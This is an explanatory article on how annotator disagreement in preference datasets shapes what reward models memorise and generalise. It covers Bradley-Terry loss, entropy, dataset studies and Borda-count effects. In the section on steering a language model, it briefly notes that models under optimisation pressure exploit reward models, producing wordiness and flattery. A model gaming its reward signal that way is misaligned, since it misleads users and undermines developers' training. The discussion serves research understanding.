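# Annotator disagreement and what reward models memorise and generalise

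## Preference pairs, reward models and entropy

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score meant to track how much people would like the response. AI developers use reward models because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but most people can pick the better of two answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), these scores guide the training of a language model.

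Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, last revised November 2026) describes RLHF as one part of post-training, the work developers do on a language model after it has learned to predict text. Where a program can check an answer, as in much of mathematics, developers now reward the model for passing the check. Human preferences matter most for style and other qualities that are hard to quantify. These are largely matters of taste, and two people comparing the same two answers often prefer different ones.

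### From a choice to a score

Reward models are trained on preference pairs. Each pair is a prompt with two responses, one of which a person has marked as better (the chosen response) and the other as worse (the rejected response). *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response lists factors to consider and is 356 words long. The other is 53 words long and begins with the point that it depends on the person. The annotators, the people who supply the labels, disagreed about which was better. Suppose for now that only one of them saw the pair, and picked the short response.

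That annotator might be a hired contractor or the user who wrote the prompt. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI system, and had them rank four to nine responses per prompt (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs. Other projects show annotators two responses and a scale running from "A much better" to "B much better". But as Lambert notes, developers commonly reduce the rating to a choice between A and B before training, so a strong preference and a weak one produce the same label.

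To build the reward model, developers usually start from a language model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number. The reward model scores the long necklace response and the short one separately. The score of one minus the score of the other is the reward gap. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical assumption from 1952, turns that gap into a probability:

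P(chosen preferred to rejected) = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap)), where gap = score of chosen − score of rejected

If the short response scores 2 and the long one scores 1, the gap is 1 and the probability is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 0.73. The probability depends only on the gap, so a score of 2 has no meaning by itself, and adding ten to every score would not change the probability.

Training then compares this probability with what the annotator did. The penalty for each pair, called the loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the recorded choice:

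loss = −ln P(chosen preferred to rejected)

With a gap of 1, the loss is 0.31. Had the annotator picked the long response instead, the same two scores would give a gap of −1, a probability of 0.27 and a loss of 1.31. An update changes the reward model's weights to lower the loss, which raises the chosen score relative to the rejected one. The last column below shows how strong this effect is at each gap, measured by the size of the loss's slope, which equals one minus the probability.

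| Reward gap | Probability of the recorded choice | Loss | Strength of the nudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The loss never reaches zero, so training on a pair that the reward model already ranks correctly still moves its two scores slightly further apart.

The 0.73 is ambiguous in a way that matters for understanding disagreement. Under the same formula, it could describe one wavering person who would pick the short response 73 times in 100, or a population in which 73% of people reliably want the short response and 27% reliably want the long one.

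### How the scores steer a language model

Once the reward model is ready, the annotators can go home. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts with no human labels at this stage. The language model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a learning algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. From each score they subtracted a penalty that grows as the language model's probabilities move away from where they started:

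reward − β × ln(probability under the new model / probability under the starting model)

The number β sets how tight this leash is. It is there because a reward model is only a stand-in for people, and a language model under enough pressure will find text that scores well without being any better. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, list wordiness and flattery among the habits that researchers have traced to this kind of exploitation. (Some training methods skip the separate reward model and adjust the language model directly on the pairs. The scoring is then implicit, but the pairs do the same job.)

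A reward model applies whatever it learned from its preference pairs, right or wrong, to prompts that no annotator saw. If it learned to score short advice above long advice, the language model will give short advice to everyone, including people who would have picked the 356-word response.

### Why one label hides disagreement

A single label on the necklace pair contains no information about those people. Disagreement is directly visible only when several people judge the same pair, and most preference data lack this. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) reports that the major public preference datasets either have one annotator per example or merge several annotators' labels into one. PRISM, a dataset of conversations between about 1,400 people and 21 language models, assigns each conversation to one participant. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, could not compare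 groups of annotators on PRISM because no two people had judged the same item. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) had to discard most comparisons in one of its datasets before measuring any split, because they had only one label.

Some datasets are exceptions. In MultiPref, the source of the necklace example, four people judged each of the roughly 10,000 pairs. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes Community Alignment, a dataset from Meta. It contains 233,319 comparisons, and at least ten people chose from each of 2,582 of its sets of responses.

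Comparable pairs offer weaker, indirect evidence of disagreement. If one person picks the short answer about necklaces and another picks the long answer about watches, they may differ in taste, or the watch question may have needed a longer answer. Ouyang and colleagues ran a similar test on groups, splitting their annotators into five, training reward models on four groups and testing on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% on the group left out, against 72.4% on the groups used for training. The drop is small, but groups of several contractors will have much the same mix of tastes, so the test could easily miss sharp differences between individuals.

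From here on, "divided pair" means any preference pair on which different annotators choose, or would choose, different responses. Many divided pairs have only one label in the data, so they look unanimous.

### Mistakes, inconsistency and real differences

Two labels can conflict because an annotator misread the prompt or clicked the wrong button, but they can also conflict without anyone making a mistake. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) define an annotation error as a label given for an invalid reason, and human label variation as different labels given for valid reasons. To tell the two apart, they had annotators explain each label and then, in a second round, judge whether the explanations were valid. Ordinary preference data do not include such explanations.

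People are also inconsistent with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They favoured the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons, rising to 73.9% where they had first called one response much better and falling to 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, though on different tasks. Ten people is very few, but it is possible that a good part of the apparent disagreement between people comes from each person's own inconsistency.

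In some cases, annotators may have no preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked in PRISM for people who had scored an identical exchange more than once on its 0–100 scale. One participant rated the same stock reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Survey researchers call this a non-attitude, an answer someone gives because the form requires one. These scores were for single responses, and the paper concedes that choosing between two concrete responses may well be easier.

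Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, put these sources into one equation, in which a label equals the true value plus deviations due to the item's difficulty, the annotator's stable tendency, and the noise of the occasion. In one of their examples, an annotator is shown the claim that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth and answers "true" one day and "false" the next, which is noise of the occasion. In another, one annotator says twice that a lack of vitamin D can raise the risk of fractures and another denies it twice, so the difference between them is stable.

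The second annotator is wrong about vitamin D, but it is hard to see what would make an annotator wrong about necklaces. Chew and colleagues therefore offer a second version of the model, in which the true value may vary from person to person. The same stable difference counts as error in the first version and as a fact about people in the second. Distinguishing it from noise requires repeated judgments by the same people as well as judgments by several people, and hardly any preference dataset has both. Repeated judgments also don't reveal when annotators disagree because they are answering different questions. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that an annotator who takes "helpful" to mean informative and another who takes it to mean emotionally supportive will each be perfectly consistent.

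### Entropy, and three things it can measure

Researchers often describe disagreement with a quantity from information theory, Shannon entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. For outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

and the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, the most that two outcomes allow. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits. A coin with heads on both sides has none, since nobody needs to wait for the toss.

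The entropy formula for the coin also works for ten annotators choosing between the two responses in the necklace pair. If they split five to five, the entropy of their choices is 1 bit. If nine pick the short response, it is 0.47 bits, and if all ten do, it is zero. Disagreement between annotators therefore means high entropy, provided the entropy is measured over their choices. The same formula applies to two other distributions in the pipeline.

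| Term | What varies | Low when |
|---|---|---|
| Choice entropy | Different annotators' choices among the same responses | Nearly everyone picks the same response |
| Response entropy | The responses that a language model produces for one prompt | The responses are nearly alike |
| Prediction entropy | The reward model's predicted preference for one pair | The predicted probability is close to 0 or 1 |

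The three entropies can differ widely. Zhang and colleagues imagine a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people want an answer that affirms their faith, and others want a secular one. Suppose users divide evenly and the language model produces secular comfort 19 times in 20. Choice entropy is then 1 bit, and response entropy, counting only those two kinds of answer, is 0.29 bits. A reward model that puts a gap of 3 between the two kinds has a prediction entropy of 0.28 bits, so its prediction is confident even though users are evenly divided.

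Verhoeven and colleagues use the phrase "low-entropy response distribution" for cases where users' preferences conflict. If the phrase refers to users' choices, it is backwards, because conflicting preferences raise the entropy of those choices.

### Memorising and generalising

A reward model generalises when what it learned from other pairs lets it correctly rank a pair it hasn't trained on. It memorises a pair to the extent that it predicts the recorded label only because that pair was in its training data. A correct answer on a training pair could come from either, so the two can be hard to tell apart. Verhoeven and colleagues separate them by training many reward models on overlapping parts of a dataset and comparing, for a given pair, the models that trained on it with those that did not.

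Developers mostly try to avoid memorisation. Lambert reports that they usually train a reward model on each pair only once. Even a single pass can cause overfitting, where the model fits its training data at the expense of new cases. This happened when the InstructGPT team shuffled all the pairs from their rankings together, because each response appeared in as many as eight different pairs. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt together in a single update prevented the overfitting.

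Memorising is sometimes the only way to get something right. English speakers form most past tenses by rule but have to memorise "went". Preference data also contain exceptions, such as a prompt for which a one-word reply is best in a dataset where longer replies usually win. No general rule about length will cover this case, and a reward model that has memorised it may handle similar prompts better. Verhoeven and colleagues cite some research in which memorisation improves performance on new data and some in which learning requires it. They think an ideal reward model would apply general rules to the obvious pairs and memorise only the difficult ones, including those that involve subtle differences or controversial topics.

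Controversial topics fit that ideal poorly. A reward model that memorises the one-word reply has stored a fact about the prompt, while one that memorises the necklace label has stored the choice of whichever annotator happened to be asked.

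## How often annotators disagree, and over what

Two public datasets, MultiPref from the Allen Institute for AI and HelpSteer2 from NVIDIA, now include several people's separate judgements of each pair, so researchers can count how many pairs resemble the necklace pair. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators each. Both teams at first released only combined labels, and NVIDIA's main release left out the pairs with high disagreement. Zhang and colleagues obtained and published the individual judgements for their paper *Diverging Preferences*.

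### How many pairs divide people

MultiPref's 189 annotators compared the two responses directly and marked one as significantly or slightly better, or called a tie. HelpSteer2's roughly 1,000 annotators instead scored each response's helpfulness from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues converted these scores into preferences, treating a difference of one point as a slight preference and two or more as a significant one.

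Zhang and colleagues call a pair diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. If two annotators slightly prefer a short answer and two slightly prefer a long one, the pair doesn't count as diverging. If three slightly prefer the short answer and one significantly prefers the long one, it does. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge. A stricter definition includes only pairs where each response had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it. In their held-out test sets, 74 of 500 MultiPref pairs (15%) and 69 of 576 HelpSteer2 pairs (12%) met this stricter definition.

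The gap between 39% and 24% may be due as much to the prompts and the rating form as to the annotators. MultiPref contains many requests that a language model might refuse, and people often disagree about refusals. An annotator who gives both responses a 4 records a tie, even if they would have picked one when asked to choose.

Zhang and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for luck:

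κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two annotators each pick the first response half the time, they will agree on 50% of pairs by chance, so an actual agreement of 75% gives a kappa of 0.5. *Diverging Preferences* uses a quadratically weighted kappa, which penalises each disagreement by the square of its distance on the scale. On a five-step scale from "first significantly better" to "second significantly better", a disagreement between opposite ends counts 16 times as much as a disagreement of one step. Kappa is then one minus the ratio of the actual average penalty to the average penalty expected by chance.

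Quadratically weighted kappa is 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. When two MultiPref annotators judge the same pair, the squared distance between their answers is on average 27% smaller than it would be if the answers were shuffled randomly among the pairs. That is weak agreement, but kappa can be this low either because annotators have different tastes or because they are careless.

### What the disagreements are about

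To find out why annotators disagreed, Zhang and colleagues read 100 randomly chosen diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories of causes. One pair can have several causes, so each column below adds up to about 160%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
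| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of capability | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |

Verbosity, the category of the necklace pair, is the most common source of disagreement in both datasets. Earlier research had found that annotators prefer longer responses on average, but many individual annotators could still prefer shorter ones.

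A prompt is underspecified if it has more than one reasonable interpretation. For example, one user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. In one response, the model described itself as a robust and scalable server, and in the other it printed a command prompt and waited for input. The aesthetic taste category includes a request for a refried beans recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky". Both responses were nonsense verse, and the annotators had to choose the one they liked more. In the errors category, a user asked for an efficient algorithm to find a generator of a mathematical group. Both responses were wrong, because one offered Pollard's rho algorithm and the other the Sieve of Eratosthenes, and neither finds generators.

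Three of the authors independently labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset to test their agreement on the causes. Kappa, which counted two people as agreeing only if they assigned exactly the same set of causes, was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. Krippendorff's alpha, which gave partial credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 and 0.62. This agreement is moderate, and the three had worked on the categories together. With samples this small, the difference between 38% and 44% means little, though verbosity's lead is probably real.

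### Taste or noise

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotator error. They report that over 75% are influenced by factors such as length, complexity or how annotators interpret an unclear prompt. In the published abstract, they argue that this challenges the usual assumption that disagreement is simply noise.

The counts don't quite support that. The errors row covers mistakes in the responses, which annotators may miss or weigh differently. There is no row for annotators who clicked the wrong button, lost interest or had no preference. If someone had misclicked on the necklace pair, a researcher reading it afterwards would still see 356 words against 53 and attribute the disagreement to verbosity. Most pairs of responses differ visibly in length or layout, and the researchers categorised only the pairs with disagreement. If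 verbosity were just as common in the pairs where everyone agreed, it would explain very little of the disagreement.

The 39% rate also does not show whether annotators have different tastes or are just inconsistent. The ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their choice only 68% of the time. In the extreme case where everyone has identical tastes and differs only through this kind of inconsistency, a 68% repeat rate would fit people who pick the better-liked response 80% of the time, because the chance of giving the same answer twice is then 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Four such people would all agree on 41% of pairs (0.8⁴ + 0.2⁴) and split on the other 59%. At the 73.9% repeat rate the paper reports for strong preferences, they would still split on 49%.

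Both figures are higher than MultiPref's 39%, but the comparison is rough. In each repeated pair, one answer used a person's own stored memories and the other did not, which is an unusual difference to judge. A participant who preferred one answer the first time and said "about the same" the second time counted as inconsistent, despite not switching sides. The 39% also excludes splits in which every preference was slight.

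A much larger group gives a somewhat better picture of human consistency. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 people who had contributed to the PRISM dataset two years before. Each talked to four language models side by side, then rated the four conversations from 0 to 100 and also ranked them. Although each person gave both judgements in the same trial, their ratings and ranking agreed on the best model only 68.8% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Over the whole ranking, the average Kendall's tau was 0.57. Tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so, ignoring ties, participants ordered about 79% of pairs consistently. By the same arithmetic, four people with identical tastes and this level of consistency would be expected to split on 41% of pairs.

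So inconsistency alone could produce a disagreement rate close to MultiPref's, and showing that annotators really differ takes other evidence. The strength of their opposing preferences is some evidence. When one annotator finds the short answer significantly better and another finds the long one significantly better, inconsistency is a less natural explanation, although annotators failed to repeat even "much better" judgements about a quarter of the time.

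*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) measured how well annotators agreed with themselves and with each other. They rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, and rated some pairs again after a long delay, with the order reversed. Each annotator's ratings were highly stable. The rank correlation between annotators was 0.688 for similarity of form, but only 0.467 for overall similarity and 0.445 for meaning, so they differed from one another consistently. But they were judging similarity, and preferences may be less stable.

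*PRISM-X* also indirectly tests how much stable personal taste preference data contains. Kirk, Liu and colleagues trained one language model on everyone's pooled PRISM ratings and a second that also adapted to each person's own ratings. If those ratings reflected large, lasting differences of taste, people should clearly have favoured the model fitted to them. They picked its opening response as the best in 31.8% of trials, against 28.5% for the pooled model, and later rated it 1.46 points higher out of 100. This small advantage could mean that the tastes were weak, or that the median of 19 comparisons per PRISM participant was too few to reveal them.

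People's stated general preferences are much steadier than their choices between particular answers. When Kirk, Liu and colleagues showed participants their own 2023 descriptions of how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that the text still reflected their preferences, although it is easy to agree with a paragraph you wrote yourself. A person can hold a settled view about AI behaviour and still waver over which of two answers fits it better.

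Some PRISM participants also happened to rate answers to two nearly identical prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 such cases, and in 136 of them the two scores were at least 15 points apart. The prompts were identical in 135 of those 136 cases, but the responses were also identical in only 65. The count of 136 therefore overstates the inconsistency, since many of these participants may have been reacting to a real difference between the responses.

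That left 44 cases with the same prompt, response and model. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that the person had no real preference in 25 of them and had made one up on the spot in another 14. One participant, for example, gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps finding it balanced the first time and evasive the second. But 18 of the 44 cases were greetings, thanks and the like, and only four involved contested values, so they provide little evidence about how stable people's preferences are on controversial topics, where a difference of taste would matter most.

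Inconsistent annotators can skew ratings in one direction, and asking more people does not average out that kind of error. Ghafouri and colleagues also examined PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. The less consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower, on a 100-point scale, than the more consistent half.

Taste and noise are also hard to separate. An annotator who slightly prefers shorter answers will choose the shorter one only a little more often than not, which fits the low repeat rate of slight preferences in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. Each label is then close to random, even though length is the true cause of the preference. A fair part of the disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 is probably of this kind, and another part probably comes from lasting differences between annotators. Nobody has measured the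 proportions by having the same annotators judge these pairs again.

### What each way of collecting labels can show

How much a developer can learn about disagreement depends on the form that annotators filled in. To tell weak preferences from firm but opposing ones, the developer needs several annotators to compare each pair of responses and record how strongly they prefer one.

| Collection format | Several people per pair | Strength of each preference | Weak preference or split? |
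|---|---|---|---|
| One label per pair | No | No | Neither is visible |
| Four comparisons (MultiPref) | Yes | Slight or significant | Partly separable |
| Three to five people scoring 1–5 (HelpSteer2) | Yes | Difference between two scores | Partly separable |
| One user scoring 1–100 (PRISM) | No | Difference between two scores | Only weak preference is visible |
| One choice out of four (Community Alignment) | For some prompts | No | Only a split is visible |

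The first row describes most preference data. For example, Anthropic's HH dataset has 169,352 comparisons and one annotator per prompt, according to Zhang, Milli and colleagues.

MultiPref's format lets a developer distinguish four slight preferences from a split in which two annotators significantly prefer each response. But four people are a small sample. If the population is evenly divided, four randomly chosen annotators will be unanimous one time in eight. If 90% of people agree, at least one of the four will dissent about a third of the time.

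HelpSteer2's scores carry similar information if they are not averaged. Suppose three annotators each give the short necklace answer a 4 and the long one a 3. The average gap is one point, reflecting a mild preference that all three share. Suppose instead that two annotators give the short answer a 5 and the long one a 2, while the third gives the short answer a 1 and the long one a 4. The gaps are 3, 3 and −3, and the average is again one point. A reward model trained on the averages would receive the same target in both cases.

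PRISM has the finest scale, but only one person rates each response. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes how participants wrote a prompt, saw up to four responses from different models and placed each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the position as a number from 1 to 100, which participants didn't see. In later turns they rated two responses at a time, both from the model they had scored highest. The researchers chose scores because a developer can turn scores into a ranking but not a ranking into scores. They acknowledge that placing a slider is harder than choosing between responses, which adds noise, and that scores from different people are not easy to compare. A 20-point gap may be a strong preference for someone who stays near the middle of the slider and a slight one for someone who uses all of it.

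Each PRISM participant wrote their own prompts, so the dataset contains splits only by coincidence. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues did find groups of people who had asked essentially the same question, including seven religious and seven non-religious participants who asked whether God exists, and their preferences differed. But different participants saw responses from different models, so they weren't disagreeing over the same pair. Differences in length, the most common cause of disagreement in the other two datasets, are also likely to matter less in PRISM. To stop length from swaying the ratings, the researchers instructed the models to keep every response to 50 words or fewer, which is three fewer than the short necklace answer.

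In Community Alignment, annotators pick one response out of four. Developers can turn each choice into three preference pairs, with the chosen response beating each of the others, but annotators don't rank the other three or say how close the decision was. Where at least ten people chose from the same set, the share who picked each response shows a split much more reliably than four labels can. These shares can still mislead when two of the responses are alike. Suppose that, for the user struggling with a loss, four people pick one secular answer, three pick another secular answer and three pick the religious one. The first secular answer beats the religious one by only four votes to three, although seven of the ten people picked a secular answer. Annotators explained their choice in 44% of comparisons, and these explanations could help to identify misreadings and arbitrary picks.

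These differences affect any measure computed across datasets. Verhoeven and colleagues calculate a user margin, meaning how strongly people prefer the chosen response, for both PRISM and Community Alignment. In PRISM, the margin is the gap between two scores from one user, so a small margin means that the user found the responses about equally good. In Community Alignment, they had to infer the margin from the choices of different users, so a small margin means that those users were divided, however strongly each of them felt.

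## What the training loss does with contradictory labels

Suppose ten annotators judge the necklace pair. Seven pick the short response, three pick the long one, and the developer trains on all ten labels. The prompt and the responses are the same each time, so the reward model can produce only one gap between their scores, and no gap fits all ten labels.

### Ten labels on one pair

Let s be the share of annotators who picked the short response, here 0.7, and let p be the probability that the reward model gives to that choice. Each label for the short response costs −ln p and each label for the long one costs −ln(1 − p), so

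average loss = −s ln p − (1 − s) ln(1 − p)

The derivative of this loss with respect to the gap is p − s, so training widens the gap while p is below 0.7 and narrows it while p is above 0.7. At p = 0.7 the labels balance, because each of the seven pushes the gap up with a strength of 0.3 (one minus the probability of that label) and each of the three pushes it down with a strength of 0.7, for a total of 2.1 in each direction.

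The best fitted probability is thus the share of people who chose the response, and the best gap is the log odds of that share:

gap = ln(s / (1 − s)) = ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85

The average loss at this gap is 0.61, the lowest any reward model can reach. When p equals s, the loss formula becomes the entropy formula with natural logarithms instead of base 2, so the lowest possible loss is the choice entropy in nats (0.61 nats is 0.88 bits).

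| Split among ten annotators | Best gap | Lowest average loss | Mean probability of the recorded labels | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 0 | No limit | 0 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 9 to 1 | 2.20 | 0.33 | 0.82 | 90% |
| 7 to 3 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 70% |
| 5 to 5 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 50% |

The 0.58 is the average probability of the ten labels, seven at 0.7 and three at 0.3. Training memorisation and test generalisation are averages of the same kind, so both would be 0.58 for a reward model that predicted the split perfectly. Accuracy can't exceed 70% because a reward model has to rank one response higher, and at least three of the ten annotators will disagree with either ranking.

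Overconfidence improves the mean probability but worsens the loss. If the score gap were 3 instead of 0.85, the mean probability of the ten labels would rise to 0.68, but the average loss would rise from 0.61 to 0.95, which is higher than if both responses had the same score.

All of this assumes that the developer keeps the ten labels. Zhang and colleagues say it is standard to replace them with the majority's choice. The pair then has one label, for the short response, and the best gap rises from 0.85 to infinity. Training on a soft label of 0.7 instead would have the same optimum as training on the ten separate labels.

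Keeping every label doesn't guarantee that a reward model will predict disagreement on new pairs. Zhang and colleagues treated each annotator's label as its own training example, and their reward models still predicted decisive preferences on held-out pairs that divided annotators. The labels record the split for pairs in the training data, but the model has to predict disagreement on a new pair from the text alone.

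### The same disagreement on different texts

Contradictory labels rarely fall on the same text. In Community Alignment, only about 2% of conversations start from a prompt the researchers supplied, and users wrote the opening prompts for the rest, according to Verhoeven and colleagues.

Suppose instead that the ten people ask about ten different gifts. Each sees a short answer and a long one, and again seven pick the short answer and three the long one. If the reward model could detect only length, the gap would again settle at 0.85 in favour of short answers. But the reward model starts out as a language model, so it can easily distinguish a question about a watch from one about a scarf. It can therefore fit every label by scoring the short answer higher for seven of the gifts and the long answer higher for the other three.

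The loss can now fall below 0.61. Widening any of the ten gaps always lowers it a little further, so no finite gap is optimal. If the three people who wanted long answers happened to ask about watches, scarves and candles, the reward model may learn to score long answers higher for those gifts, even though the preference depended on who asked. Accuracy can reach 100% on the training pairs, but when people from the same population ask about new gifts, it still can't exceed 70% unless the text contains some clue to what each person wants.

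*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) shows how much damage a single label can do, using an example with three responses whose true scores are 1, 0 and 0. Somewhat noisy annotators compare the first response with the second 1,000 times but with the third only once. That one comparison has a 27% chance of favouring the third response. If it does, fully minimising the loss makes the third response's score infinitely higher than the first's, and a language model trained on these scores will learn to give a response whose true score is 0. With unlimited comparisons of every pair, the scores would converge to the true ones.

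A theorem Ford proved in 1957 specifies when the best scores are finite. Suppose we draw an arrow from one response to another, among responses to the same prompt, whenever at least one annotator preferred the first. If the arrows lead from every response to every other, directly or through intermediate ones, there is a single best set of gaps between the scores, and all of them are finite. With only two responses, this requires at least one annotator to disagree with the others. Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero (2026), in *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules*, found that 1,320 of 1,399 sets of judgements in OpenAI's CoVal dataset meet the condition. An isolated pair with one label never meets it, so no finite gap is best for that pair, even if other annotators would have disagreed with the label.

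In practice the gaps stay finite because training stops. Verhoeven and colleagues trained reward models for three passes through the data and saw the loss drop sharply after each pass. The pattern continued in five runs that they extended to ten passes. They conclude that the models had memorised all the pairs. Average loss can't show that every pair was memorised, but the drops are hard to explain unless the models had retained a good deal about particular pairs. Accuracy on held-out pairs was slightly lower after three passes than after one, falling from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community Alignment.

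### Conversation history as a clue to the user

Reward models usually receive the earlier conversation along with the question, so the same question can appear in different inputs. Suppose two users both ask whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One has already written "just the answer, please", and the other has written three paragraphs about a sister's taste in jewellery. The first picks the short response and the second picks the long one. A reward model that sees the earlier messages can fit both labels, but without them the labels contradict each other and the best it can do is score the two responses equally.

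A reward model might fit contradictory labels by learning that people who ask for brevity prefer short answers, or by associating the mention of a sister with long answers. Both lower the training loss, but only the first would help with new users. In PRISM, the conversation history is also a sample of what the user liked, since its responses come from the language model that the user had scored highest.

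Verhoeven and colleagues included the history but gave their reward models no information about the users. Even so, user characteristics were among the strongest predictors of memorisation in Community Alignment, mainly because the reward models did much worse on unseen pairs from people with no more than a secondary education. These users' English and topics were similar to everyone else's, but almost all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the reward models picked up this trait through the users' prompts and preferences. That is plausible, but the evidence is a statistical association, and nobody has identified the wording that would reveal the trait.

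Recognising a user could not have helped on the held-out pairs in this experiment, because each user's conversations were either all in the training data or all held out. Most chatbots are in the same situation when someone new uses them.

### A mild consensus and a sharp split

The ideal gap is 0.85 whether ten annotators each choose the short response 70% of the time, or seven always choose it and three never do. In both cases, the next stage of training pushes the language model equally strongly towards short answers. This does little harm if all ten share the same mild preference, but if they are sharply split, three people in ten always get the answer they didn't want.

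Adding annotators won't resolve this if each of them makes only one comparison. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research that treats alignment as a voting problem, reports that one comparison per person cannot distinguish a population where everyone is indifferent from one split evenly between strong opposing preferences. Two comparisons per person are enough to recover the mix of preferences, under fairly mild assumptions about how those preferences are structured.

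Another survey, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), cites a seemingly stricter result, that pairwise choices cannot identify the mix at all and rankings of three or more responses are necessary. The assumptions differ, but both remedies require more than one judgement from the same person. Halpern and colleagues also cite work showing that asking people to pick the best of three responses is nearly always enough, again under suitable assumptions. By that logic, Community Alignment's choices of one response out of four may contain useful information about who wants what. Developers lose some of that information when they break each choice into three pairs.

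### Pooled preferences as a Borda count

A reward model has to fit many comparisons at once. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what happens to its scores when the labels depend on what they call hidden context, meaning any information that affects the labels but isn't part of the model's input. Examples include who the annotator is and which instruction the annotator was following.

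Their main theorem is that training on pooled preferences ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule. A response's Borda count is the share of annotators who prefer it to another response, averaged over all the other responses. The theorem assumes that there are unlimited labels, that every pair of responses is compared equally often, and that the reward model can give each response any score.

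The proof uses the same slope as the ten-label example. When the loss is lowest, each response's predicted probabilities of beating the others add up to the total of its actual shares of wins. Raising a response's score raises all of those probabilities, so the response with the larger total of actual shares must get the higher score. Halpern and colleagues trace this identity to Ernst Zermelo, who published it more than twenty years before Bradley and Terry.

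Suppose we add a third response to the necklace example, a padded copy of the long answer that every annotator likes slightly less than the original. Six annotators rank the short answer first, then the long one, then the padded one. The other four rank the long answer first, then the padded one, then the short one.

| Response | Preferred to short | Preferred to long | Preferred to padded | Borda count |
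|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Long | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Padded | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

If the annotators had compared only the short and long answers, the short one would have scored 0.41 higher. With the padded answer in the data, the long answer scores about 0.31 higher than the short one. The reward model therefore predicts that 58% of people prefer the long answer to the short one, although 60% actually prefer the short one. The annotators' preferences between these two answers haven't changed, but the long answer's score is higher because they easily prefer it to the padded copy.

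Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, found the same sensitivity in real opinions. They used a Pew survey in which 5,101 Americans said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They estimated from the answers how much Republicans, Democrats and everyone else favoured each of the four options, and ranked the options by Borda count. When they moved a fifth of the total weight to change how often each option appeared in the comparisons, a different option came first. More data would not have helped because the calculation already assumed an unlimited amount.

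*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* also argues that the Borda count promotes mediocrity. Its example has three groups of equal size. The first values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second values the short one at 4, the medium one at 1 and the long one at 0. The third values the medium one at 1 and the others at 0. The medium summary has the highest Borda count, although the long and short summaries each have a higher average value (1.33, against 1 for the medium one).

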